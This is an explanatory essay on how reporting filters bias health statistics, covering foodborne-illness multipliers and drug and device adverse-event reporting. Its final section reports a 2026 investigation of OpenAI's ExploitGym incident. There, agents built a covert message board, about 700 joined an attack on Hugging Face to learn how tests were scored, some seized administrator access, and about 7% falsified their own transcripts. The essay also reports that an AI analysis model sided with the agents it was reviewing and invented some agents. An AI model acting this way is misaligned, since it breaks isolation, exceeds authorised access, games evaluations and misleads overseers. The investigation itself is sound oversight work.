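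Salmonella's exact rank is uncertain because only three people in the cohort had it. The ranks of adenovirus and astrovirus are also uncertain, since the sensitive tests for these viruses may have picked up harmless infections in people who were ill for another reason. But the main change in the order is secure, because the lower limit for norovirus in the community, 3,910 cases per 100,000, is above the upper limit for Campylobacter, 1,430.

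The multiplier of 147 is misleading partly because it includes illnesses that could never have been reported under a named pathogen. Laboratories found nothing in about 60% of the cohort's samples, and national surveillance didn't routinely cover sapovirus, the second most common virus in the cohort. For the ten pathogens compared, there were about 48 community cases per report combined. The other 99 cases per report were illnesses whose probability of referral was zero or close to it, and an analyst who applies the full multiplier attributes them to the pathogens that laboratories report most.

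The pathogens also differ in where their cases drop out.

| Pathogen | Community cases per consultation | Consultations per report | Community cases per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella | 3.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Campylobacter | 7.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| Norovirus | 22.7 | 12.7 | 288 |

Norovirus has a multiplier about 61 times that of Salmonella. A factor of 6.7 arises because people with norovirus are much less likely to see a doctor, and the remaining factor of 9 arises after the consultation. Patients' decisions about whether to see a doctor are enough to change which pathogen appears most common. According to the Food Standards Agency's summary of the study, norovirus was in 16.5% of samples from ill people in the community and Campylobacter was in 4.6%. Among patients who had gone to a doctor, norovirus was in 12.4% of samples and Campylobacter in 13%.

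Even these separate multipliers are ratios of cases in one population to reports from a slightly different one. Tam and colleagues point out that norovirus reports come mainly from outbreaks in institutions, which their study left out, so the number of cases per report outside these outbreaks is probably higher than 288. They also excluded people who had recently been abroad. If the national reports include travellers, the multiplier is too low for infections that people often catch abroad.

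The earlier English study found the same pattern. For every reported case, there were 3.2 cases in the community for Salmonella, 7.6 for Campylobacter and 1,562 for small round structured viruses, now called noroviruses.

### Studies that recruit only reported cases

Epidemiologists often look for the causes of an infection with case-control studies, which compare the habits of infected and healthy people. National reports are a convenient source of infected people. To examine whether using them could mislead, Tam, Rodrigues and O'Brien (2003), in *The study of infectious intestinal disease in England*, analysed which people with diarrhoea consulted a doctor. According to the later UK paper's summary, people were more likely to seek care if they had more severe illness, recent foreign travel or lower socioeconomic status.

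Each of these traits can therefore look like a cause of infection when it only makes infected people more likely to see a doctor. Suppose that travel has no effect on the risk of an infection, and that 10% of infected people and 10% of healthy people have recently been abroad. If infected travellers are twice as likely as other infected people to consult a doctor, 18% of the reported cases will be travellers. A case-control study would then give an odds ratio of 2.0 for travel, although the true value is 1.0.

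Reports may exaggerate the link between deprivation and stomach infections. The UK study found little evidence that these infections were more common among poorer people in the community. If poorer people are more likely to see a doctor when they fall ill, reports will still show more infections among them, and a health department could spend money on kitchen hygiene in poorer households that are at no greater risk than others. Because severe infections are more likely to be reported, anything that makes an infection worse without making it more likely will also be too common among reported cases.

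One way to reduce this bias is to compare people reported with one infection to people reported with another, since both groups passed through the same gatekeepers. If travel affects the chance of seeing a doctor equally for Campylobacter and Salmonella, its effect on reporting cancels out. But any real risk that the two infections share, such as eating undercooked chicken, also cancels out, so the comparison can only show how their causes differ.

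### The American chain of multipliers

A cohort study is expensive and records few cases of a rare infection. American estimates instead start from laboratory reports and scale them up, as Morris (2011) explains in *How Safe Is Our Food?*. One multiplier corrects for under-reporting, which happens when a laboratory confirms an infection but the health authorities never hear of it. Another corrects for under-diagnosis, which covers patients who don't see a doctor, doctors who don't request a sample, and tests that miss the pathogen.

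Suppose there are 1,000 reports of an infection. One in five infected people sees a doctor, doctors test a quarter of those, the test detects 70% of infections, and laboratories report 90% of what they detect. The chance that an infection is reported is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 3.15%, so the 1,000 reports represent about 31,700 infections.

Errors in the probabilities multiply. If each of the four probabilities were off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of about 2.1, giving a range from 15,300 to 65,800. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be a factor of about 1.4. The probabilities also have to be specific to the infection. A survey of everyone with diarrhoea would underestimate the chance of seeing a doctor for an infection that usually causes severe illness, making the final estimate too high.

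Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated that 31 pathogens caused 9.4 million foodborne illnesses a year. A 2025 revision with the same main title attributes an estimated 9.9 million illnesses in 2019 to just six pathogens. Its 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true number, given the model) is 5.9 to 15.4 million. The two totals can't show whether food became more dangerous, because they cover different sets of pathogens and the interval is far wider than the gap between them.

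The American and British methods have different weaknesses. The British cohort had about 219 norovirus cases, so the interval for norovirus is fairly narrow, but it had only three Salmonella cases, and the upper limit for Salmonella is 15 times the lower one. The American chain of multipliers doesn't depend on a rare infection turning up in a cohort, since analysts can take the chance of seeing a doctor from surveys of people with similar symptoms. But nobody has counted the infections it estimates, so a mistaken probability can go unnoticed.

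In the American revision, too, norovirus caused the most illness, with 5.5 million cases, compared with 1.9 million for Campylobacter and 1.3 million for Salmonella. But Salmonella caused the most deaths, 238 of 931. The reports' emphasis on bacteria is therefore misleading about which infections cause the most illness, but less so about which cause the most deaths.

### When a weight goes stale

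A multiplier is correct only while people, doctors and laboratories behave as they did when researchers measured it. The overall British multiplier changed little, from 136 community cases per national report in the 1990s to 147 in 2008–09, because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Community cases per consultation rose from about 6 to 15, while consultations per report fell from 23 to about 10. Anyone tracking consultations would have concluded that stomach infections had almost halved, when the community rate had risen by about 40%. Tam and colleagues suggest that more people were looking after themselves and that some infections may have become milder.

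The norovirus multiplier changed much more, from 1,562 to 288, although the first figure was very uncertain. An analyst who applied the old multiplier to the reports of 2008–09 would have estimated 25,600 norovirus cases per 100,000 people, nearly as many as all stomach infections combined. The measured figure was 4,700. According to Tam and colleagues, norovirus was about as common in the community as in the 1990s when they compared results from similar tests. The multiplier therefore fell mainly because a larger share of cases reached the statistics.

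The British multipliers are 17 years old. The Food Standards Agency's *Foodborne disease estimates for the United Kingdom in 2018* still started from the 17 million cases from 2008–09. *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community* (Rowland, Sexton and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust the multipliers. More patients now get advice from pharmacies, websites and telephone services, the pandemic may have changed when people seek care, and laboratories have switched to molecular tests that detect more pathogens.

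Rowland and colleagues also cite the rotavirus vaccine, which British infants have received since 2013. If the vaccine halves both infections and reports, the multiplier of 43 community cases per report is still right, and only the old total of about 780,000 cases a year is out of date. But if vaccinated children who catch rotavirus have milder symptoms, their parents may be less likely to take them to a doctor, which would raise the true multiplier.

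Official figures described in *England reports increase in Giardia infections* (Herriman, 2026) show that laboratory reports of Giardia, an intestinal parasite, rose from 5,450 in 2024 to 6,069 in 2025. The UK Health Security Agency thinks new tests that look for many pathogens at once are probably contributing. Multiplying the increase by 14, the 2008–09 estimate of infections per laboratory report, gives about 8,700 additional infections. If better testing explains the whole increase, there were no additional infections, and the multiplier should have fallen to 12.6.

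The multiplier also depends on which test the researchers used in the community. The figure of 14 is based on an older method that found about four Giardia cases in the cohort. When Tam and colleagues added a molecular test, they found about nine, which would raise the multiplier to roughly 33.

The third British study is meant to replace these figures. It again follows a community cohort and patients who see a doctor, and it compares both with routine practice and national reports. Recruitment ended in August 2025, and the Food Standards Agency's *The third study of infectious intestinal disease in the UK (IID3)* gave 1 October 2026 as the planned completion date. No new multipliers seem to have been published by early October.

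The Food Standards Agency's interim report, *Understanding the true burden of infectious intestinal disease in the UK* (2025), found that norovirus was the third most common pathogen in the samples tested so far, whereas it was the most common in 2008–09. This doesn't show that norovirus has declined, because the new study tests for several bacteria that the previous one didn't, including other disease-causing strains of E. coli. Any of these could have overtaken norovirus simply because they are now being tested for.

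## Drug and device reports that pass through the manufacturer

A manufacturer has more to gain from passing on fewer complaints than a family doctor has from sending fewer stool samples to a laboratory, because a complaint about its product can lead to a new warning, a recall or a lawsuit. The manufacturer also decides whether a complaint is reportable. Regulators have therefore set legal rules for which complaints must be reported. US law gives drug companies little choice about most complaints but gives device makers considerably more.

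### How a company sorts a complaint

Suppose a woman calls a company to say that her father went to hospital after taking its tablets, or after his insulin pump stopped. Safety staff have to establish whether this is an adverse event, whether it was serious, whether it was expected, and whether the product might have caused it. US regulations treat the answers differently for drugs (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*) and devices (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*).

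| Question | Drugs | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an adverse event? | Any adverse event associated with use counts, including an overdose or a failure to work | Only deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions can trigger a report |
| Was it serious? | Death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or a comparable medical event | Death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again |
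| Was it expected? | Yes, if the label lists it with the same severity and detail | Makes no difference |
| Did the product cause it? | Matters only for cases from studies done after approval | Reportable if the device may have caused or contributed to the harm |
| Deadline | 15 days if serious and unexpected; otherwise quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly | 30 days |

The device deadline drops to five working days if the company must act to prevent substantial harm to public health, or if the regulator has asked for faster reports (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*). European device deadlines are shorter. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, lists 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

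A change to a drug's label can look like a change in its safety. If the label mentions only hepatitis, a case of hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) counts as unexpected because it is more severe, and the company must report it in a 15-day alert. Suppose the company receives 20 such cases a quarter, 12 from the United States and 8 from abroad, and then adds necrosis to the label. The American cases now go into periodic reports, but the company no longer has to report the foreign ones, because periodic reports don't have to cover them. The 15-day alerts fall from 20 to 0 and total required reports fall from 20 to 12, although the drug is as dangerous as before.

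A drug company can't lawfully withhold an ordinary American complaint on the grounds that something else caused the illness. It can withhold an event from a study conducted after approval on those grounds, because it has to send an alert only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible, and periodic reports don't cover study cases.

Device makers make this kind of judgement about every complaint. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a company doesn't have to report an event if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers qualify, and they may work for the company. RAPS's *Device Reporting Requirements for Manufacturers* quotes guidance that also exempts events due solely to user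 error, provided nobody died or was seriously injured. If a confusing screen leads nurses to enter the wrong dose and they correct it in time, the company could classify each episode as user error, and the regulator would not learn of the problem.

### Doctors who never tell anyone

Most drug reactions are lost before a company can screen any reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. A median of 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median, one report represents about 17 reactions, but across the middle half of studies it could represent anything from 6 to 50, so a single multiplier would be no more reliable here than it was for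 stomach infections.

In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share missing from reports was 85%. Compared with the median for all reactions, this suggests that a serious reaction is about 2.5 times as likely to be reported as a typical one, so the reports make reactions look more severe overall than they are. But the higher reporting rate for serious reactions may depend on the setting. In five general-practice studies, the median share missing was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, while in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. Hospital staff were similarly unreliable at reporting serious incidents on their own wards.

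These percentages cover the whole route from patient to regulator, so they can't show how many reports were lost inside companies. The main cause of under-reporting is probably that doctors and nurses don't report events. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

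A company that withholds a few reports can bias the regulator's data more than doctors who fail to report most reactions. Suppose 1,000 patients have a serious reaction, doctors tell the company about 150, and the company passes on 140. If the doctors' failure to report was unrelated to the details of the case, the 150 are a fair sample of the 1,000. But if the ten reports the company withheld were about patients who were taking no other medicine and had no other illness, the regulator has lost the cases that best show the drug was to blame.

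### Deaths in the wrong category

A device company also chooses how to label the reports it sends. In MAUDE, the public database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), each manufacturer's report appears as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The label matters because death is the only category in which the agency routinely reviews every report.

Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched reports outside the death category for patients who had died. Their software picked out reports containing at least one term that suggested a death, and the researchers read a random sample of 1,000. The patient had died in 23% of them (95% interval 20% to 25%). According to PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration*, the findings suggest that about 17% of all events that ended in death were in other categories. The true share may be higher, because the search couldn't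 find deaths described in words that weren't on its list.

Some of these reports followed the rules. FDA requires the death category if the device may have caused or contributed to the death, or if the cause is unknown, so a company can properly file a report under "malfunction" when the device malfunctioned but the patient died of something unrelated. Reports are also sometimes wrongly filed as deaths. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about devices that use machine learning and found two in the death category. Both concerned the same blood glucose monitor, and according to both narratives, something else caused the death.

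### Reports that arrive late

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between a manufacturer learning of an event and reporting it to FDA. It used all 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

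The share of late reports was therefore at least 13.6%, and as much as 29.1% if every report without a usable date was late. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives the number of late reports as over 1.2 million. That total must include the reports without usable dates, because only about 600,000 reports have dates that show they were late.

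Combining the totals in HealthDay (2025) with the late reports in HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* gives the share for each category.

| Category | All reports | Late reports (approximate) | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,000 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 400,000 | 14% |

Companies reported deaths fastest, so a recent extract from the database would make events look slightly more severe than they are. The larger problem is that a few companies send most of the late reports. According to RAPS, three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of them. Suppose one of these companies receives 100 complaints a month about a fault and sends half of them seven months late. The regulator would see 50 reports a month at first and then 100, and might conclude that the fault had become twice as common.

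RAPS mentions deliberate withholding and the time needed to verify an event as possible explanations for late reports. Verification is a weak excuse under the US rule, which lets a company file an incomplete report on time, explain what is missing, and add the rest later. The study covers only reports that eventually arrived, so it can't show how many events companies never reported.

### Six million reports outside the public database

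For two decades, FDA also acted as a gatekeeper between manufacturers and the public. Its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which began in 1997, exempted some device makers from filing individual reports of well-known problems and let them send quarterly summaries instead. The agency granted 108 of these exemptions, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The exemptions didn't cover deaths, apart from some involving heart valves. FDA received the summaries but didn't put them in MAUDE because their format was incompatible, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

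When the programme ended in 2019, FDA released more than six million of these records. MAUDE contains about 7.7 million device records for 1999 to 2018, so roughly two-fifths of the combined total had been missing from the public database. This proportion is approximate because both collections count some events more than once.

The gaps were much larger for some products. In 2016, MAUDE showed 84 reports of harm related to surgical staplers, while almost 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions went to the FDA's internal database, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. Matt Baretich, an engineer who advises hospitals on device safety, told KFF Health News that he might have looked for such reports, found nothing and assumed there wasn't a problem.

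Many of the missing reports described injuries. In the first nine months of 2018, FDA accepted over 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme, so about four in five described an injury. Breast implants accounted for more than 350,000 apparent injuries in summary reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

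A separate exemption for reports connected with lawsuits limited what FDA's own advisers saw. In February 2019, a panel reviewing a type of pelvic mesh saw data on 476 adverse events from 2017 but did not hear about nearly 12,000 reports that eight mesh makers had filed that year under the exemption. FDA said these reports contained too little detail to show whether they were relevant. It later ordered the mesh off the market.

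Manufacturers of more than 5,500 types of device may still report malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in summary form, and these summaries appear in MAUDE. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* says that releasable information submitted under any exemption now goes there too. One summary can represent many events, so anyone counting events has to add up the number of events given in each row rather than count the rows.

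### The reporting odds ratio

Even a complete set of reports couldn't show how risky a product is, because reports don't include the number of people who used it without trouble. Analysts can still check whether one reaction accounts for an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This is called disproportionality analysis, and a common measure is the reporting odds ratio.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions |
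|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 990 |
| All other drugs | 990 | 98,010 |

Among reports about drug A, the odds of liver injury are 40 to 990, or about 1 to 25. For all other drugs they are 990 to 98,010, or 1 to 99. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 4.0, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 5.5. A common convention is to investigate if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports.

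The calculation doesn't require a count of users because many differences cancel out. If drug A had ten times as many users, both numbers in its row would be ten times as large. If doctors were twice as likely to report liver injuries as other reactions, whatever the drug, both numbers in that column would double. In both cases, the ratio would still be 4.0.

A filter that favours or suppresses one particular combination of drug and reaction changes the ratio, just as hospital admission changed the odds ratio between diabetes and gallbladder disease. If the maker of drug A withheld half of its reports at random, the ratio would still be about 4.0. If it withheld three in four of its liver injury reports and no others, 10 would remain and the ratio would fall to 1.0, which means no signal.

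A ratio of 4.0 also doesn't mean that drug A quadruples the risk of liver injury. A drug that doubled the frequency of every reaction would have ratios of 1.0 for all of them, so this method couldn't detect the danger.

### How publicity distorts the reports

News coverage could produce the invented table even if drug A were harmless to the liver. Suppose the database had 10 reports of liver injury for drug A, giving a ratio of 1.0, when a newspaper claimed that the drug damaged the liver. Doctors and patients who had blamed liver injuries on something else now report them, and the number rises to 40. If the article had instead made people four times as likely to report any reaction to drug A, the number of reports would have quadrupled but the ratio would have stayed the same.

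Publicity about another drug can hide a real problem. If a scandal adds 3,000 liver injuries from drug B to the second row, the odds there rise to about 1 to 25. Drug A's ratio drops from 4.0 to 1.0, although its own reports haven't changed. An analyst who knows to leave drug B out of the comparison can restore the signal.

FDA says the number of device reports may change without any change in the true rate, for reasons that include media coverage, its own public announcements, and changes in how much doctors use a technology or how companies report. All of these could have contributed to the rise in MAUDE device records from 1.05 million for 2018 to 2.89 million for 2025, as could the end of summary reporting.

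The dates in MAUDE can help distinguish reports prompted by news coverage from reports that a manufacturer delayed. If a burst of reports about events from years earlier arrives soon after a news story, this suggests that the story prompted people to come forward. A company clearing a backlog would produce a similar burst, but many records also give the date when the manufacturer first received the information. If that date falls long before the story, the company probably delayed reporting it. An analyst can remove the story's effect by using only the reports that FDA received before it appeared, though this leaves fewer cases.

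### The case for letting companies sort

FDA receives over two million device reports a year. A hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient may all report the same event, which creates four records. The manufacturer is well placed to notice that they match. It can also test the returned device and question the hospital, and the regulation requires it to investigate each event. In one of the glucose monitor cases, a woman called to report her husband's death, and a later clarification established that the death was unrelated to the monitor. Shuren similarly argued that summary reporting had freed the agency's reviewers to focus on new and poorly understood risks.

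These are good reasons to have manufacturers investigate complaints, but weaker reasons to let them withhold any, because the regulator can't analyse a case it never receives. A company could instead send every case with its own opinion of the cause. The drug rule comes close to this for ordinary American complaints, and it reduces the legal risk by letting a company deny that a report is an admission. The regulator does receive many coincidences, such as heart attacks in elderly patients who would have had them anyway, but it can set those aside later.

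### Checking the complaints that companies kept

eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* requires device makers to document how they decided whether each event was reportable, whereas a nurse who decides not to fill in an incident form usually leaves no record of that decision. FDA staff may inspect and copy the device makers' event files, which must be kept for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. Drug companies must keep records of all known adverse events for ten years, and FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if they fail to keep records or make reports.

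The records make reverse sampling possible, and inspectors already do something similar. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* instructs them to use sampling tables to select event files. This procedure may have changed, because the instructions cite the numbering of an older quality regulation. Its replacement took effect on 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Medical Devices Quality Management System Regulation Technical Amendments* (2025).

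If a company should have reported 40 of the 2,000 complaints it did not report, an inspector who reads 30 of the 2,000 at random has a 54% chance of missing all 40. Reading 150 lowers that chance to 4%. The inspector also has to sample from all complaints rather than only from event files, because the company may never have opened an event file for a complaint it dismissed at once.

Regulators can also bypass the manufacturer and look for harm in medical records, insurance claims and registries of patients with a particular device. Shuren describes an FDA programme, under development since 2012, that would use software to search large sets of these data for safety problems. The data include the number of patients treated, which is missing from manufacturers' reports and is needed to calculate rates of harm. If leaks develop in 50 of 10,000 patients treated with one surgical stapler and 20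 of 10,000 treated with another, the rates are 0.5% and 0.2%, regardless of what either company chose to report.

The comparison works only if hospitals record which device they used, which is why FDA requires manufacturers to mark devices with a unique code. Surgeons might also choose the first stapler for harder operations, which would raise its leak rate even if it worked perfectly. Routine data can also miss much of the harm, as diagnosis codes did in the American hospitals. If hospitals overlook the same share of leaks with both staplers, both rates are too low, but the first is still two and a half times the second.

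## The transcripts OpenAI gave to outside investigators in 2026

Three researchers investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Unlike the inspectors who check device makers' files, they could not demand records and worked from those the company agreed to share. But they found a way to measure how much those records left out. An early batch covered only about a quarter of the messages about the incident, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller batch.

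In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its AI models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, each running commands on a virtual computer, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal software store. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the tests were scored.

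These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their main evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

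### Three sets of transcripts

OpenAI first shared about 80 selected transcripts. The investigators asked for more, and by the end of their first visit they had about 285. OpenAI said it had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

That rule favours severe cases. An agent that used the message board to cheat on its test, but took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, was less likely to be in the set. If 280 of the 285 agents in the set had joined the attack, a reviewer who took the set as typical would conclude that 98% of the agents on the board had joined, when the true figure was about 58%.

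On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader collection that would show whether they had seen everything relevant. They were willing to continue with the existing transcripts if their report could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because the broader collection would have taken much longer to assemble. OpenAI reversed that decision after tests showed how large the gaps were.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address, and found 1,196. An unreleased research model produced 1,074 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, produced the other 122. Adding the earlier transcripts brought the total to about 1,300, which implies that roughly 100 of the original 285 did not match the new search, perhaps because those agents never accessed the board.

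The new rule was better because it depended on whether an agent had come across the board, not on what the agent did afterwards. It was also simple enough for an outsider to understand what it would leave out.

### Tracing messages to their authors

The investigators also had a copy of the message board, whose contents didn't depend on which transcripts OpenAI had selected. This let them use a form of reverse sampling, in which they drew messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they couldn't find the author, its transcript was probably missing.

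The first test used the set of 285. Of 100 random messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and traced six. It then drew its own sample of 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The investigators ran the last test themselves, on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts.

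| Transcripts | Messages | Searched by | Authors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | Investigators | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same 15 | OpenAI | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | About 300 clearly about the attack | OpenAI | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | Investigators | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to 100% |

The exact binomial intervals account for chance in sampling but assume that the search never overlooks an author. OpenAI found three more authors in the same transcripts, so at least three of the investigators' 12 failures came from the first search and not from gaps in the data. Some of OpenAI's own searches probably failed too, and it put the coverage at roughly 30%. A figure between 25% and 30% fits all three early results.

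The 285 transcripts were about 22% of the final set of 1,300. If OpenAI had picked that many at random, they would have covered about 22% of the attack messages on average. Searching for signs of the attack covered only slightly more.

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers messages on any subject. If about 15 of the 100 were again about the attack, and the investigators identified who wrote all 15, the interval for attack messages alone would run from 78% to 100%. That would be less precise than the figure for all messages but still far above the 20% to 30% of the earlier set, so the difference in subject can't explain the improvement.

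Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The test supports "over 95%" fairly well, since a sample of 100 would miss at most one author only about 4% of the time if the true coverage were 95%. "Well over" depends more on the single best estimate. (The categories in their published breakdown add up to 101 messages, so they may have counted one twice.)

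The investigators could identify the agent behind a message more often than the exact command that wrote it. They located the command for 93 of the 100 messages, with an interval of 86% to 97%. For six others, they could identify only the agent. Three of those six messages were dated after the agent's transcript ended, and two came from periods missing from the transcript because the agent's virtual computer had reset to an earlier state. The investigators therefore estimate that they had transcripts for nearly all of the agents, but for only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

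Some transcripts stop early, so the missing tenth of the activity includes more of the final stages of agents' work than a random tenth would. The investigators didn't closely study which cheating methods agents used when submitting their answers, and the missing endings would have made those methods harder to identify.

### What tracing could not find

Tracing missing transcripts has to start from the board. Late in their work, the investigators extracted messages from the transcripts to build a more detailed database. They note that this database could not have revealed a missing transcript, because every message in it came from a transcript they already had.

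Sampling that starts from the board cannot select an agent that posted nothing there. Agents also communicated in other places, including other parts of the software store and Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the copied section held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. They had no comparable figure for messages sent outside the store, though their scans of the transcripts suggested that these were a small minority.

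Any messages deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July would also be missing. Agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board a day earlier. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed, and they think deletions are unlikely to have changed the record much.

OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. The tests are good evidence against an accidental gap but weaker evidence against the deliberate removal of an agent's messages and transcript together, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. OpenAI's own larger test confirmed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, a result that a company trying to hide them would not want to publish.

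### Files sent in fragments

Anyone drawing a random message must first decide what counts as one. The board limited the length of each entry, so agents cut files into pieces and posted each piece separately. Of about 1.2 million entries that agents had marked as messages, 1,048,169 were fragments of 5,855 files, or about 179 per file. In a random draw of entries, a file in 1,000 pieces would be 1,000 times as likely to turn up as a one-line question.

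Wijk and colleagues labelled each fragment with the number of fragments in its file, so that they could weight it by one divided by that number:

> number of files = sum, over all fragments, of (1 ÷ number of fragments in the same file)

Each of the 1,000 fragments of one file then counts as 1/1,000, so together they count as one file. This is inverse-probability weighting, which is also used to correct for long illnesses in a clinic.

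| | Entries | Share of entries | Items after weighting | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,048,169 | 94% | 5,855 | 8% |
| Other messages | 70,677 | 6% | 70,677 | 92% |

Without the weights, the board appears to have been used mainly for transferring files, but with them it appears to have been used mainly for conversation, with agents sometimes attaching files.

Each fragment's weight should be one divided by the number of its file's fragments in the copy, which isn't always the number the agent meant to send. About 1,370 of the files were incomplete or corrupted. If 400 of a file's 500 fragments survive, weighting each one by 1/500 counts the file as 0.8, while weighting each by 1/400 counts it as one. Where a file's name stated the intended number, the investigators compared it with the number they found, and the two matched in the vast majority of cases.

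The table leaves out another 81,751 entries that the investigators couldn't classify. They suspect that most are also file fragments. Counting each one as a message would more than double the board's message count.

The tracing tests didn't include files, so the result of 99 in 100 doesn't directly apply to them. Nobody tested whether coverage of files is similar, but it probably is, since an agent that posted files would usually have posted messages too.

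### Which conclusions changed

Cotra told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that the investigators' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. Their view changed most on how well the agents had worked together. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the full set, they could see who had written and read each message, and they reconstructed projects in which dozens or hundreds of agents had divided up the work.

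Some of the investigators' earlier mistakes came from not knowing who had written the messages. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. Once they could trace almost any message to its author, they became more confident that each name usually referred to one agent.

On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed clear evidence of this, although every case the investigators saw was a small and obvious test. Low coverage probably doesn't fully explain why they hadn't noticed earlier, because the set of 285 would have contained about 20 falsified transcripts if they were spread evenly. The earlier searches had looked for other kinds of deception, and the investigators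 added a search for tampering only after a follow-up analysis turned up some examples.

As coverage improved, the investigators also had more days, better methods and answers from more OpenAI staff, and the company had raised the speed at which they could run AI analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the change in their views came from the additional transcripts.

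On all three visits, as their coverage grew, the investigators found that agents often tried to get past automated checks but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They looked for attempts to deceive humans in 10 to 30 transcripts on the first visit, all 285 on the second and the full set on the third. They caution that the search could still have missed a few much worse cases.

The investigators also kept, without a similar test, their finding that agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task. They based it on a search of only 10 to 30 of the 285 transcripts, in which they saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. If they checked 30 random transcripts, up to 12% of the full set could still contain such a conclusion. If they checked 10, up to 31% could. The many explicit quotations make it hard to doubt that agents often knew, but they can't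 show how many did not.

### AI agents as a second filter

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts and picked out a small number of passages for them to inspect. So even when the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, an automated gatekeeper selected what they read.

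Wijk and colleagues found that the model acting as gatekeeper often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. According to The Indian Express, Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" and Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous".

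GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. A different model might have had different biases, though it could still have missed important passages.

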